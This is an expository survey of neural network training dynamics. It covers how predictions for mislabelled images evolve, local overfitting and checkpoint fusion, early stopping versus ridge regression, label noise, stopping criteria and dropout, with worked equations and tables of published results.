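Averages over a dataset don't show what happens to individual images. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) recorded the class probabilities that a network predicted for each training image throughout training. They compared these with the image's true class distribution $p^*$, the proportions in which the classes occur among pictures that look like it. If 60% of the animals in similar blurred pictures are cats and 40% are dogs, then $p^*$ is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The dataset still gives each such picture a hard label. They call an image difficult when its hard label is far from $p^*$, either because the image is ambiguous or the label is wrong.

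The network's predictions for easy images went almost straight to the label. For difficult images, they first moved towards $p^*$, which was not used in training, and only later turned towards the given label.

The reason lies in how a training step on one image affects the predictions for another. Suppose the optimiser takes a step on image $u$, which has label $y_u$ and predicted probabilities $p_u$. If $J_u$ contains the derivatives of the image's logits with respect to all the weights, the chain rule turns the logit gradient $p_u - y_u$ into a change in the weights:

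$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J_u^{\top}(y_u - p_u)$$

This step changes the logits of any other image $o$ by $J_o\,\Delta\theta$. The softmax function turns that into a change in probabilities, so for a small learning rate

$$\Delta p_o \approx \eta\, A_o\, K_{ou}\,(y_u - p_u), \qquad K_{ou} = J_o J_u^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A_o$ converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. $K_{ou}$ measures how similar the two images are for this network, and it is large when the same weights affect the logits of both in the same way. The last factor is the remaining error on image $u$.

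Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" and 20 similar photographs correctly labelled "cat". The mislabelled image has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to each of the other 20. In every epoch, the optimiser takes one step on each of the 21 images.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat, mislabelled image | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability of cat, similar images | 0.50 | 0.98 |
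| Push towards cat from similar images | 20 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 2.0 | 20 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.08 |
| Push towards dog from the image's own label | 1 × 0.50 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 |

At first the similar images outweigh the wrong label by four to one. Once the network classifies them confidently, their errors are close to zero, so they have little influence. The mislabelled image still has a large error, so its own label now has the most influence on its prediction. The same thing happens to an ambiguous image with a legitimate label. Its neighbours have a mixture of labels, so together they move its prediction towards that mixture until the network has fitted each neighbour individually.

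This argument assumes that images the network treats as similar have similar class distributions, and that enough of their labels are right. It also assumes this similarity stays roughly constant, although it can change as the network learns. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) reports that similarity was relatively stable in an experiment on MNIST, and attributes the turn in the path mainly to the shrinking errors.

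Ren and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, with three classes drawn from Gaussian distributions so that they could calculate $p^*$ exactly. At the early stopping point, chosen by validation accuracy, most of the predictions for training examples were close to $p^*$. At the end of training, the predictions were almost identical to the hard labels, and they differed most from $p^*$ on the difficult examples.

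On real photographs the pattern is much harder to see. Ren and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and recorded its predictions after every batch. For an easy image, the probabilities settled quickly on the correct class. For a difficult one they jumped around so much that the plotted points covered almost the whole range of possible predictions. A turn towards the given label became visible only in a moving average of the form

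$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha\, p_t.$$

When they used such an average to produce new training labels, they updated it once per epoch with $\alpha = 0.05$, so the weight of an old prediction halves about every 13.5 epochs. Averaging makes sense here, as in SoftTarget regularisation, because the raw paths are noisy and a single checkpoint's prediction for a difficult image may be unrepresentative.

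A count of corrected labels is better evidence than the plotted paths, because smoothing can make a noisy curve look more orderly than it is. Ren and colleagues changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and checked how often the network's top class was the original, correct one. An untrained network matched about 10% by chance. When early stopping would have ended training, the network gave the original class for around 70% of the changed images, and the moving average did so for more than 80%. By epoch 400 the network had memorised all the wrong labels.

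These were favourable conditions, since only 2% of the labels were wrong and correctly labelled neighbours could easily outweigh them. Ren and colleagues also used CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each labelled by many people, and used the spread of the human answers to approximate $p^*$. Before overfitting set in, the averaged predictions were closer to the human answers than the raw predictions were. The difference was small over all the images but larger for the most difficult ones. On a mostly clean dataset, then, the detour through $p^*$ probably matters for only a minority of images.

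### Local overfitting

The update formula also applies to test images, even though training doesn't use their labels. When a training step helps the network memorise an odd training image, it also changes the network's predictions for similar test images. The network may therefore begin to misclassify some test images while it begins to classify others correctly, which Stern and colleagues call local overfitting. Their forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test images that the network gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at the end of training.

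Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 test images correctly at epoch 50. By the end of training it has learned 60 of the other 220 and forgotten 40 of the 780:

$$78\% + 6\% - 4\% = 80\%.$$

Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, so the accuracy curve shows no sign of overfitting. But a network that had learned the 60 new images without losing the 40 old ones would have reached 84%.

Local overfitting also helps explain double descent. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, found that when test accuracy improved for the second time, the newly correct images were mostly ones that the network had misclassified before the dip. Many of the images it had lost during the dip stayed misclassified. Most of the training images that the network was still learning at this late stage had correct labels. It was apparently learning real but difficult patterns while memorising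 wrong labels, and accuracy rose or fell depending on which had the greater effect.

Forgetting is weaker with clean labels, but Stern and colleagues found it in every combination of network and dataset they tried. On ImageNet, larger versions of ConvNeXt forgot more. The small, medium and large versions had accuracies of 83.2%, 83.3% and 82.9%. Less training data also increased forgetting. A ResNet trained on 10% of CIFAR-100 forgot considerably more during the first 50 epochs than the same network trained on larger shares. Both results fit the traditional view that large networks and small datasets make overfitting worse.

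Some of this forgetting must be chance. The prediction for an image near the boundary between two classes can switch back and forth, and every checkpoint will get a few images right that the final network gets wrong. However, Stern and Weinshall point out that the network had classified many of its final errors correctly for much of training. The last epochs at which it got them right were also clustered, as if it had lost whole groups of similar images together, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that. But neither observation shows how much of the forget fraction is random switching. The erratic paths that Ren and colleagues recorded for difficult training images suggest that the amount could be substantial.

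A simple model shows how a network can lose an image for good without any wrong labels. Stern and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, in which every layer only takes weighted sums. If the weights are expressed along the directions in which the data vary, each one approaches its final value at its own rate:

$$w_j(n) \approx w_j^{\text{final}} - \lambda_j^n \bigl(w_j^{\text{final}} - w_j(0)\bigr)$$

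Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda_j$ is smaller for directions with more variation, so the network learns them faster. For example, a fast direction ($\lambda = 0.9$) might eventually contribute +1 to the score of a test image's correct class, and a slow one ($\lambda = 0.99$) might contribute −1.5. If both weights start at zero, the score is +0.61 after 20 steps, turns negative at step 110 and is −0.30 after 200. The network classifies the image correctly at first because it learns the dominant pattern sooner, then misclassifies it once the weaker pattern's negative contribution is larger. Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2025), in *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the points this theory predicts will be forgotten correlate with those that real deep networks forget.

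### Recovering forgotten images

If earlier checkpoints were right about images that the final network gets wrong, combining them should recover some accuracy. Stern and colleagues' method, Knowledge Fusion, begins with the epoch that has the highest forget fraction on a validation set. It averages the probabilities from that checkpoint and its two neighbours, then mixes them with those of the final network:

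$$p = \varepsilon\, p_{\text{early}} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p_{\text{final}}$$

The method tries every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. It then recalculates the forget fraction relative to the mixture, adds another checkpoint, and continues until accuracy stops improving. The main experiments used half of the test images for validation, and the accuracies below come from the other half. Holding out 10% of the training images instead gave almost identical results. Stern and Weinshall found that 5–10% of the checkpoints gave nearly all of the gain.

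| Network on ImageNet | Single network | Average of last checkpoints | Average of evenly spaced checkpoints | Knowledge Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Knowledge Fusion improved all four networks by between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The gain grew with the size of the ConvNeXt, from zero for the small network to 0.3 points for the medium one and 1.0 for the large one, in line with the forget fractions. For three of the four networks in the table, however, one of the simpler averages did almost as well, so choosing checkpoints by what the network has forgotten made a clear difference only for ViT-B/16.

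Better accuracy from averaging predictions doesn't prove that the network had forgotten anything, because different networks make partly different errors, which tend to cancel. On clean CIFAR-100, combining independently trained ResNets raised accuracy from 78.9% to 82.1%, while Knowledge Fusion reached 79.4%.

The results with wrong labels are more informative. When Stern and colleagues changed 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels according to a fixed rule, a single network reached 50.0% accuracy, an ensemble of independently trained networks reached 55.2%, and Knowledge Fusion reached 63.4%. Cancelling errors can hardly explain why checkpoints from one training run beat several separate networks by eight points, so the earlier checkpoints must have contained something that the networks had lost by the end of training. Knowledge Fusion also helped, though less, with human labelling errors,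 raising accuracy from 54.5% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100N, where people mislabelled about 40% of the images.

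## When does early stopping help, and which signal should trigger it?

Early stopping keeps one checkpoint and discards everything the network learned afterwards. It is older and simpler than Knowledge Fusion, which searches a finished training run for images that the network has since forgotten. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) trace early stopping to applied mathematics in 1974 and to neural networks in 1989 in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Early stopping can help only if a model learns useful patterns before it fits noise. For linear models trained on squared error, simple algebra shows when that happens and how much stopping early helps.

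### Least squares, one direction at a time

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of inputs $x$. Least squares chooses the weights $w$ that minimise the average squared error on $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2$$

Inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Photographs, for example, differ greatly in overall brightness, but the contrast between two neighbouring pixels is nearly always small. The amount of variation along a direction, $\lambda$, is also the curvature of the loss along it, so the loss is steeper and learning is faster in directions where the inputs vary more.

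Let $\hat{w}$ be the weight along one direction that fits the training data best. The gradient is $\lambda(w - \hat{w})$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $\hat{w}$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Starting from zero, gradient descent has covered the fraction

$$f = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

of the distance after $t$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, fifty steps cover 0.995 of it in a strong direction with $\lambda = 1$, but only 0.049 in a weak one with $\lambda = 0.01$. After 5,000 steps the model has fitted the weak direction too.

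Whether this last stage helps depends on how much the weak directions have to do with $y$. Let $b$ be the true weight and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the training labels. The noise moves $\hat{w}$ away from $b$ by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. On new examples, the direction then adds

$$\lambda b^2 (1-f)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} f^2$$

to the expected squared error of the prediction. The left-hand term is signal that the model hasn't learned yet, and the right-hand term is noise that it has learned. Fitting a direction completely always adds the same amount of noise, $\sigma^2/n$. The signal it gains is $\lambda b^2$, which tends to be small where $\lambda$ is small.

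Suppose a model has one strong direction ($\lambda = 1$, $b^2 = 1$) and a hundred weak ones ($\lambda = 0.01$, $b^2 = 0.1$), and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\sigma^2/n = 0.01$.

| Steps | Fraction fitted, strong direction | Fraction fitted, weak directions | Signal not learned | Noise learned | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.100 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.012 | 0.103 |
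| 500 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.037 | 0.165 | 0.202 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The error is lowest, at 0.101, after about 95 steps. By step 5,000, nearly all of the improvement has been lost. With a hundred times as much training data, the noise would add only about 0.01 in total, so stopping early would gain almost nothing.

Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best stopping time for a single direction. Measured as $\eta$ times the number of steps, it is

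$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{b^2 n}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

a formula that Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, quote from earlier work by Advani and colleagues. In the example it comes to 46 steps for the strong direction and 95 for the weak ones. A model with many different directions has many different best times, so any single stopping time is a compromise.

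Natural images vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others, with strengths that fall off roughly as a power law. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) works out how linear models learn from such data. The model again fits the strong directions first. Test error falls at first because the bias (the average distance from the true weights) shrinks, then rises because the variance (the scatter of the learned weights around their average) grows.

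### How close is this to ridge regression?

Ridge regression, the standard way to restrain a linear model, adds a penalty $\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights to the average squared error and trains to convergence. It fits each direction to the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$, so, like early stopping, it holds back the weak directions most. The two methods are roughly comparable when $\kappa = 1/(\eta t)$, so fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to $\kappa = 0.2$.

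| Curvature $\lambda$ | Fraction fitted, 50 steps | Fraction fitted, ridge with $\kappa = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.395 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

Ali and colleagues proved that, with this matching and very small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights. The bound holds at every stopping time and for any set of inputs. If each method uses its best setting, and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

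Early stopping is in fact exactly equivalent to a ridge regression that has a separate penalty for each direction:

$$\kappa_t(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{e^{\eta t \lambda} - 1}$$

After fifty steps the penalty is 0.007 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.195 for $\lambda = 0.01$, and both penalties shrink towards zero as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) checks this kind of equivalence between early stopping and a penalty numerically. It estimates the penalties from a linear model stopped at step 500, and solving the regression with those penalties recovers the early-stopped weights.

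The likeness ends with the strong directions, which ordinary ridge regression shrinks much more. Whether that matters depends on where the signal is. From the error formula above, the best fraction to fit in any direction is

$$f^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/(n b^2)}.$$

If $b^2$ is the same in every direction, this is exactly ridge regression with $\kappa = \sigma^2/(nb^2)$, and no stopping time can do as well. If the signal lies mostly in the strong directions, a ridge penalty large enough to suppress the weak directions also removes signal. In the worked example, the best ridge penalty is about 0.07 and gives an error of 0.105, slightly worse than the 0.101 from early stopping.

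This dependence probably explains why recent theoretical papers rank early stopping and ridge penalties in opposite orders. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) concludes that the best ridge penalty can come close to the lowest error any method could achieve, but the best stopping time cannot. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) is subtitled "Implicit Regularization Dominates Explicit Regularization".

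### Do noisy labels make stopping necessary?

In the least-squares example, label noise is the only reason to stop. Researchers have often applied this reasoning to neural networks, and some theory for classifiers supports it. In the logistic regression setting that Wu and colleagues studied, an early-stopped classifier can get close to the best possible error rate with a number of examples polynomial in the problem's difficulty, while any classifier that fits every training label may need exponentially many.

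Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested whether deep networks behave in the same way. They trained networks on 2,800 cat and 2,800 dog images from CIFAR-10 with their true labels, plus 1,400 automobile images labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. During training, they measured the test error on 2,000 new cat and dog images, and the memorisation error, which is the share of automobile images for which the network didn't give the assigned label. If fitting noise does harm, the test error should rise as the memorisation error falls.

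The networks included a convolutional network with internal features fixed at their random starting values, trainable networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each design had three sizes, with about 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per image. The fully trainable networks trained for 1,500 epochs on squared error, without augmentation or weight decay. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová averaged 28 to 30 runs for each curve.

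In small, shallow and fixed-feature networks, test error fell and later rose as the networks fitted the automobiles, which is what the usual account predicts. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and that error hardly rose afterwards, so stopping them early would have gained almost nothing.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then varied the training method. With cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a falling learning rate, they trained five network designs with about 2.7 million weights each. Each network's test error levelled off after it had fitted all the random labels and stayed level for the rest of training, which lasted up to 2,000 epochs. Using a 16-layer residual network, the researchers also varied the number of training images (from 1,536 to 9,216), the batch size, and the share of random labels (up to 80%). These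 changes strongly affected the final test error, but none made it rise substantially late in training.

The automobiles make this a fairly easy test, because the network can learn that cars have arbitrary labels without changing how it classifies cats. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. The larger deep networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some designs trained with squared error had become visibly worse by then. Half of these random labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong. Arpit and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues saw accuracy fall with ten classes and larger shares of wrong labels, so the new experiment doesn't contradict them. It shows that a substantial amount of label noise isn't enough by itself to make early stopping worthwhile.

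### A model in which fitting noise does no harm

To find out how this is possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler problem exactly. They studied kernel methods, which predict a new example's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The function that measures similarity, called the kernel, stays fixed throughout training. In their artificial data, a linear rule determines most of the labels and a fraction $\varepsilon$ are random.

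When the inputs have very many dimensions, the kernels studied behave like the sum of two parts. The linear part, of strength $\mu_1^2$, compares examples by the features the rule depends on. The remaining part, of strength $\mu_\star^2$, in effect makes each training example similar only to itself, so the method can fit a single odd label with almost no effect on predictions for other examples.

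At the end of training, the method has fitted every label, including the random ones. But the contribution of each direction to predictions on new examples is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + b_k}, \qquad b_k = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

which is the formula for ridge regression with $b_k$ as the penalty. The kernel therefore has regularisation built in, and this doesn't prevent it from fitting the training labels. The best amount depends only on the share of random labels:

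$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This is 0.94 for 10% random labels, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%.

If $b_k$ is smaller than $b_c$, the kernel provides too little regularisation. Test error falls, then rises as the method fits the random labels, so early stopping helps. If $b_k$ is larger than $b_c$, test error falls until the method has fitted all the training data, but the final error is higher than with a kernel where $b_k = b_c$. If the two are equal, test error also falls until the end, and the final error is lower than any other kernel in the family can achieve at any stopping time.

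The size of the training set doesn't change this boundary, but it does change how much early stopping helps. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined, early stopping didn't help when fewer than 26% of the labels were random. Above that, they found gains of a few tenths of a percentage point. An explicit ridge penalty can supply exactly the missing regularisation and reach the lowest possible error, whereas early stopping always falls slightly short.

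The deep networks' training curves look much like those of the best kernel. However, the theory assumes a fixed kernel, whereas a network changes its internal features as it learns. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training would produce features with the right balance. The theory also assumes that the rule is no more likely to depend on strong directions in the data than on weak ones. This assumption may not hold for photographs.

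### Why shallow networks can still need stopping

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, the target depends on one hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. They used a method from statistical physics to approximate how training proceeds when the network, the training set and the number of inputs are all very large.

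Training has three stages, whose timing depends on the number of hidden units, $m$. At first the network finds the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together. Training error then declines slowly for a long time while test error stays roughly constant. Once the training time is comparable to $m$, the network begins to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, and test error rises to the level of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. The network loses the direction it had found, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

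The two studies agree on two-layer networks, which also got worse late in training in the cats-and-dogs experiment. Together, the studies suggest that depth matters, but neither explains why. Training time may also explain the difference. Montanari and Urbani found that wider networks start to overfit later, so a large network may finish a run of fixed length before overfitting begins. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's runs were long by ordinary standards, but performance could still have declined with more training.

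These results also don't show whether the test loss rises. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured classification error on the test images, and Montanari and Urbani measured squared error on a continuous quantity. In the cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling long after the networks had fitted every label because the logits were still growing. Growing logits can raise the test loss while accuracy stays the same. Early stopping may then give much better probabilities without improving accuracy.

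### Patience

The formula for the best stopping time depends on the strengths of the signal and the noise, which nobody knows in advance. Hoang and colleagues estimate a stopping time for linear models from the training data alone, by finding where an upper bound on the expected error stops falling. They applied this to MNIST by training a linear model on a network's internal features. Their method suits models with no more weights than training examples, which excludes most image classifiers. In practice, engineers decide when to stop by monitoring performance on a validation set.

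Patience is the number of epochs engineers wait for the chosen validation measure to improve before they stop training and keep the checkpoint with the best value. In the CIFAR-10 run by Erkek and colleagues, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, so a rule based on loss keeps that checkpoint whatever the patience. Accuracy was 73.7% at epoch 4, 73.4% at epoch 5 and 74.8% at epoch 6. A rule based on accuracy stops at epoch 5 and keeps the epoch 4 checkpoint if the patience is one epoch, but with a patience of two it reaches epoch 6 and keeps that checkpoint instead.

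If patience is set too low, training stops at a chance fluctuation, but raising it uses more computing time. Even with a high setting, training can stop before a late improvement. In the wide networks that showed double descent, the second fall in test error could come hundreds of epochs after the first minimum.

Lutz Prechelt made the standard early comparison of stopping rules in the 1990s, testing 14 on several tasks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't stop me now* that Prechelt already distinguished the epoch at which training ends from the checkpoint one keeps. They study which validation measure works best for each decision.

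### Loss or accuracy?

Apicella and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 datasets of tabular data, such as medical and financial records. They ran all training to a fixed final epoch, so they could compare checkpoints chosen from the whole run with those chosen only from the epochs up to where early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs would have ended it.

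For each choice they calculated the relative gap

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best test accuracy in the run} - \text{test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint}}{\text{best test accuracy in the run}}.$$

The table shows the 95th percentile of these gaps for networks trained with cross-entropy, so the figures describe nearly the worst outcomes rather than typical ones. C-Loss, one of the validation measures, has an upper limit, so a very confident mistake adds little more to it than an ordinary one.

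| Validation measure | Images, whole run | Images, patience of 20 | Tabular data, whole run | Tabular data, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Accuracy | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| C-Loss | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.193 | 0.163 |

If the best checkpoint in a run has a test accuracy of 75%, a gap of 0.183 means choosing one with 61.3%, a gap of 0.018 means 73.7%, and a gap of 0.030 means 72.8%. Choosing by validation cross-entropy could therefore greatly reduce the test accuracy of the image classifiers. The gap was the same with and without the patience rule, which suggests that premature stopping wasn't the problem. The loss reached its minimum long before accuracy peaked. C-Loss did well on the same networks, which fits the explanation that a few confident mistakes dominate the cross-entropy.

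Accuracy is less reliable for deciding when to stop than for choosing among finished checkpoints. On the tabular data, it gave the smallest gap of the three measures when the whole run was available, but the largest when it was also used to decide when to stop. This is probably because accuracy changes in steps and can stay level for many epochs while the network is still improving, and a tie doesn't count as progress under the patience rule. The smallest tabular datasets had about 135 validation examples, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.7 percentage points.

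The worst failures occurred when the training loss and the validation measure didn't match. For image networks trained with C-Loss, a patience rule based on cross-entropy gave a gap of 0.904, so in the worst runs training stopped before the network had learned much. Apicella and colleagues found no measure that was best in every setting. They used one image architecture, one patience value, and no data augmentation, and warn that other choices could change the ranking.

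Someone who can complete a full training run can save checkpoints and choose among them afterwards instead of deciding when to stop. If the goal is accuracy on images, these results support choosing by validation accuracy or a bounded loss.

### Stopping on refinement error

Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy ignores the predicted probabilities, while choosing by validation loss ends training too soon when the model becomes overconfident. Berta and colleagues proposed keeping the checkpoint with the lowest refinement error, which they estimate by the validation loss after temperature scaling. Overconfidence then hardly affects the choice, and temperature scaling corrects any overconfidence in the chosen checkpoint.

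They trained an 18-layer ResNet and a WideResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer, for 300 epochs on three datasets, with ten runs for each combination. Training included weight decay, random crops and flips, and cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image. They held out a tenth of the training set for validation. They applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint before testing it, so the differences below come only from the choice of epoch.

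| Network and dataset | Test loss, chosen by loss | Test loss, chosen by accuracy | Test loss, chosen by refinement | Test accuracy, chosen by loss | Test accuracy, chosen by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
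| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Choosing by refinement brought small gains. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the test loss by about 3% for both networks, well outside the margins of error, and left accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell by 2–4% and accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but choosing by accuracy did almost as well. On SVHN, choosing by refinement did almost no better than choosing by loss.

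In these experiments, choosing the checkpoint by validation loss lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, far less than in Apicella's worst runs. The difference probably comes mainly from the training method, although one study reports averages and the other near-worst cases. Apicella's image networks were trained without augmentation, so they could fit the training images quickly and become overconfident early. Augmentation and weight decay slow this down. The choice of validation measure matters less when the training method already limits overconfidence.

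Refinement-based stopping requires fitting a temperature after every epoch, which is a quick search for a single number. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the hard label, needs no fitting and is less sensitive to overconfidence than cross-entropy. Choosing the stopping epoch by Brier score worked as well as choosing it by refinement on CIFAR-10, but gave no clear improvement over cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

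The size of the validation set also limits the method. Berta and colleagues tried it on 196 tabular datasets, and its advantage became clear only on those with at least about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them used for validation. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to show which measure was better. On the larger ones, the ordinary loss reached its minimum earliest on average and accuracy peaked late, so a patience rule based on that loss will often end training before refinement error reaches its minimum.

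## How does dropout change what is learned?

Dropout switches off a random selection of units in each training step, whereas early stopping limits the number of steps. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout needed no early stopping.

### The algorithm

Let $p$ now stand for the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is $1-p$. For every training image, the algorithm draws a mask: a random number $r_j$ for each unit, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each unit's activation $h_j$ by $r_j$, so a logit becomes

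$$s = \sum_j w_j r_j h_j + b.$$

Backpropagation runs through this thinned network, so the weights attached to a dropped unit get no gradient from that image. At test time every unit is active, and the algorithm multiplies the units' outgoing weights by $p$ so that the next layer receives the same average input as in training.

Suppose four units have activations of 2, 1, 4 and 3, and weights to the cat logit of 0.5, 1, −0.25 and 1, so their contributions are 1, 1, −1 and 3. With $p = 0.5$, all 16 possible masks are equally likely.

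| Units kept | Cat logit |
|---|---|
| All four | 4 |
| First and third | 0 |
| Third only | −1 |
| All except the third | 5 |
| Average over all 16 masks | 2 |
| Test time: all four, weights halved | 2 |

Most software now divides the kept activations by $p$ during training instead, and leaves the weights unchanged at test time. Srivastava and colleagues usually kept hidden units with probability 0.5 and input pixels with probability 0.8. Training with dropout took two to three times as long, because the random masks made the gradients noisy.

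### Averaging many networks

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, all sharing one set of weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, partly as a computationally efficient way to average the predictions of a huge number of networks.

With one hidden layer and $p = 0.5$, halving the weights gives an exact average. Let $s_k(m)$ be the logit for class $k$ under mask $m$. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the thinned networks give to class $k$ is proportional to

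$$\Bigl(\prod_m e^{s_k(m)}\Bigr)^{1/2^n} = e^{\bar{s}_k},$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average logit over all masks. The network with halved weights produces exactly this logit, as in the example above.

With more hidden layers, halving the weights only approximates the average over all dropout masks, but the approximation is good. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) used networks with 20 hidden units so that they could run all $2^{20}$ masks (about a million) on every test example. On seven two-class tasks, the error rates of the exact average and the approximation did not differ significantly. In a larger MNIST network, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the single network with scaled-down weights.

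A network trained with dropout therefore predicts much like an average of its thinned versions, but this doesn't prove that averaging lowers the error. Warde-Farley and colleagues also trained 360 separate MNIST networks, each with its own fixed mask and its own random resample of the training set, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble misclassified 1.66% of test digits, while one network trained with dropout misclassified 1.06%. Sharing weights between the thinned networks seems to matter a good deal. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, since 360 is very few next to the $2^n$ possible thinned networks and the researchers had tuned the training settings for dropout.

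### Units that depend on each other

The other original explanation is that dropout prevents co-adaptation. In ordinary training, the gradient for each unit is computed with all the others present, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. Such a combination may fit the training images but fail on new ones. With dropout, a unit has to be useful alongside many different selections of other units.

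The early evidence came from pictures of the features that hidden units learned. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, one with dropout and one without, to reconstruct MNIST digits. Each had 256 hidden units. Single units in the dropout network detected edges, strokes and spots, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. Both networks reconstructed test digits about equally well, so the pictures show that dropout changes the features but not that the new features predict better.

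Linear regression gives a more exact version of the idea. Suppose dropout acts on the inputs $x_{ij}$, where $i$ numbers the examples and $j$ the inputs. The prediction for example $i$ is then random, with mean $p\sum_j x_{ij}w_j$ and variance $p(1-p)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance. Summed over the examples, and written in terms of the test-time weights $\tilde{w}_j = p\,w_j$, it is

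$$\sum_i \Bigl(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\tilde{w}_j\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j \tilde{w}_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

On average, dropout adds a penalty on large weights, as ridge regression does. But dropout's penalty grows with the size of the input, so measuring an input in different units doesn't change the predictions.

The penalty's effect depends on how many inputs carry the same information. If $k$ inputs are identical and unrelated to the rest, the best solution gives them equal weights that add up to $k/(k + \frac{1-p}{p})$ times the least-squares value.

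| | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty factor $(1-p)/p$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fraction kept, one input | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fraction kept, two identical inputs | 0.89 | 0.67 |
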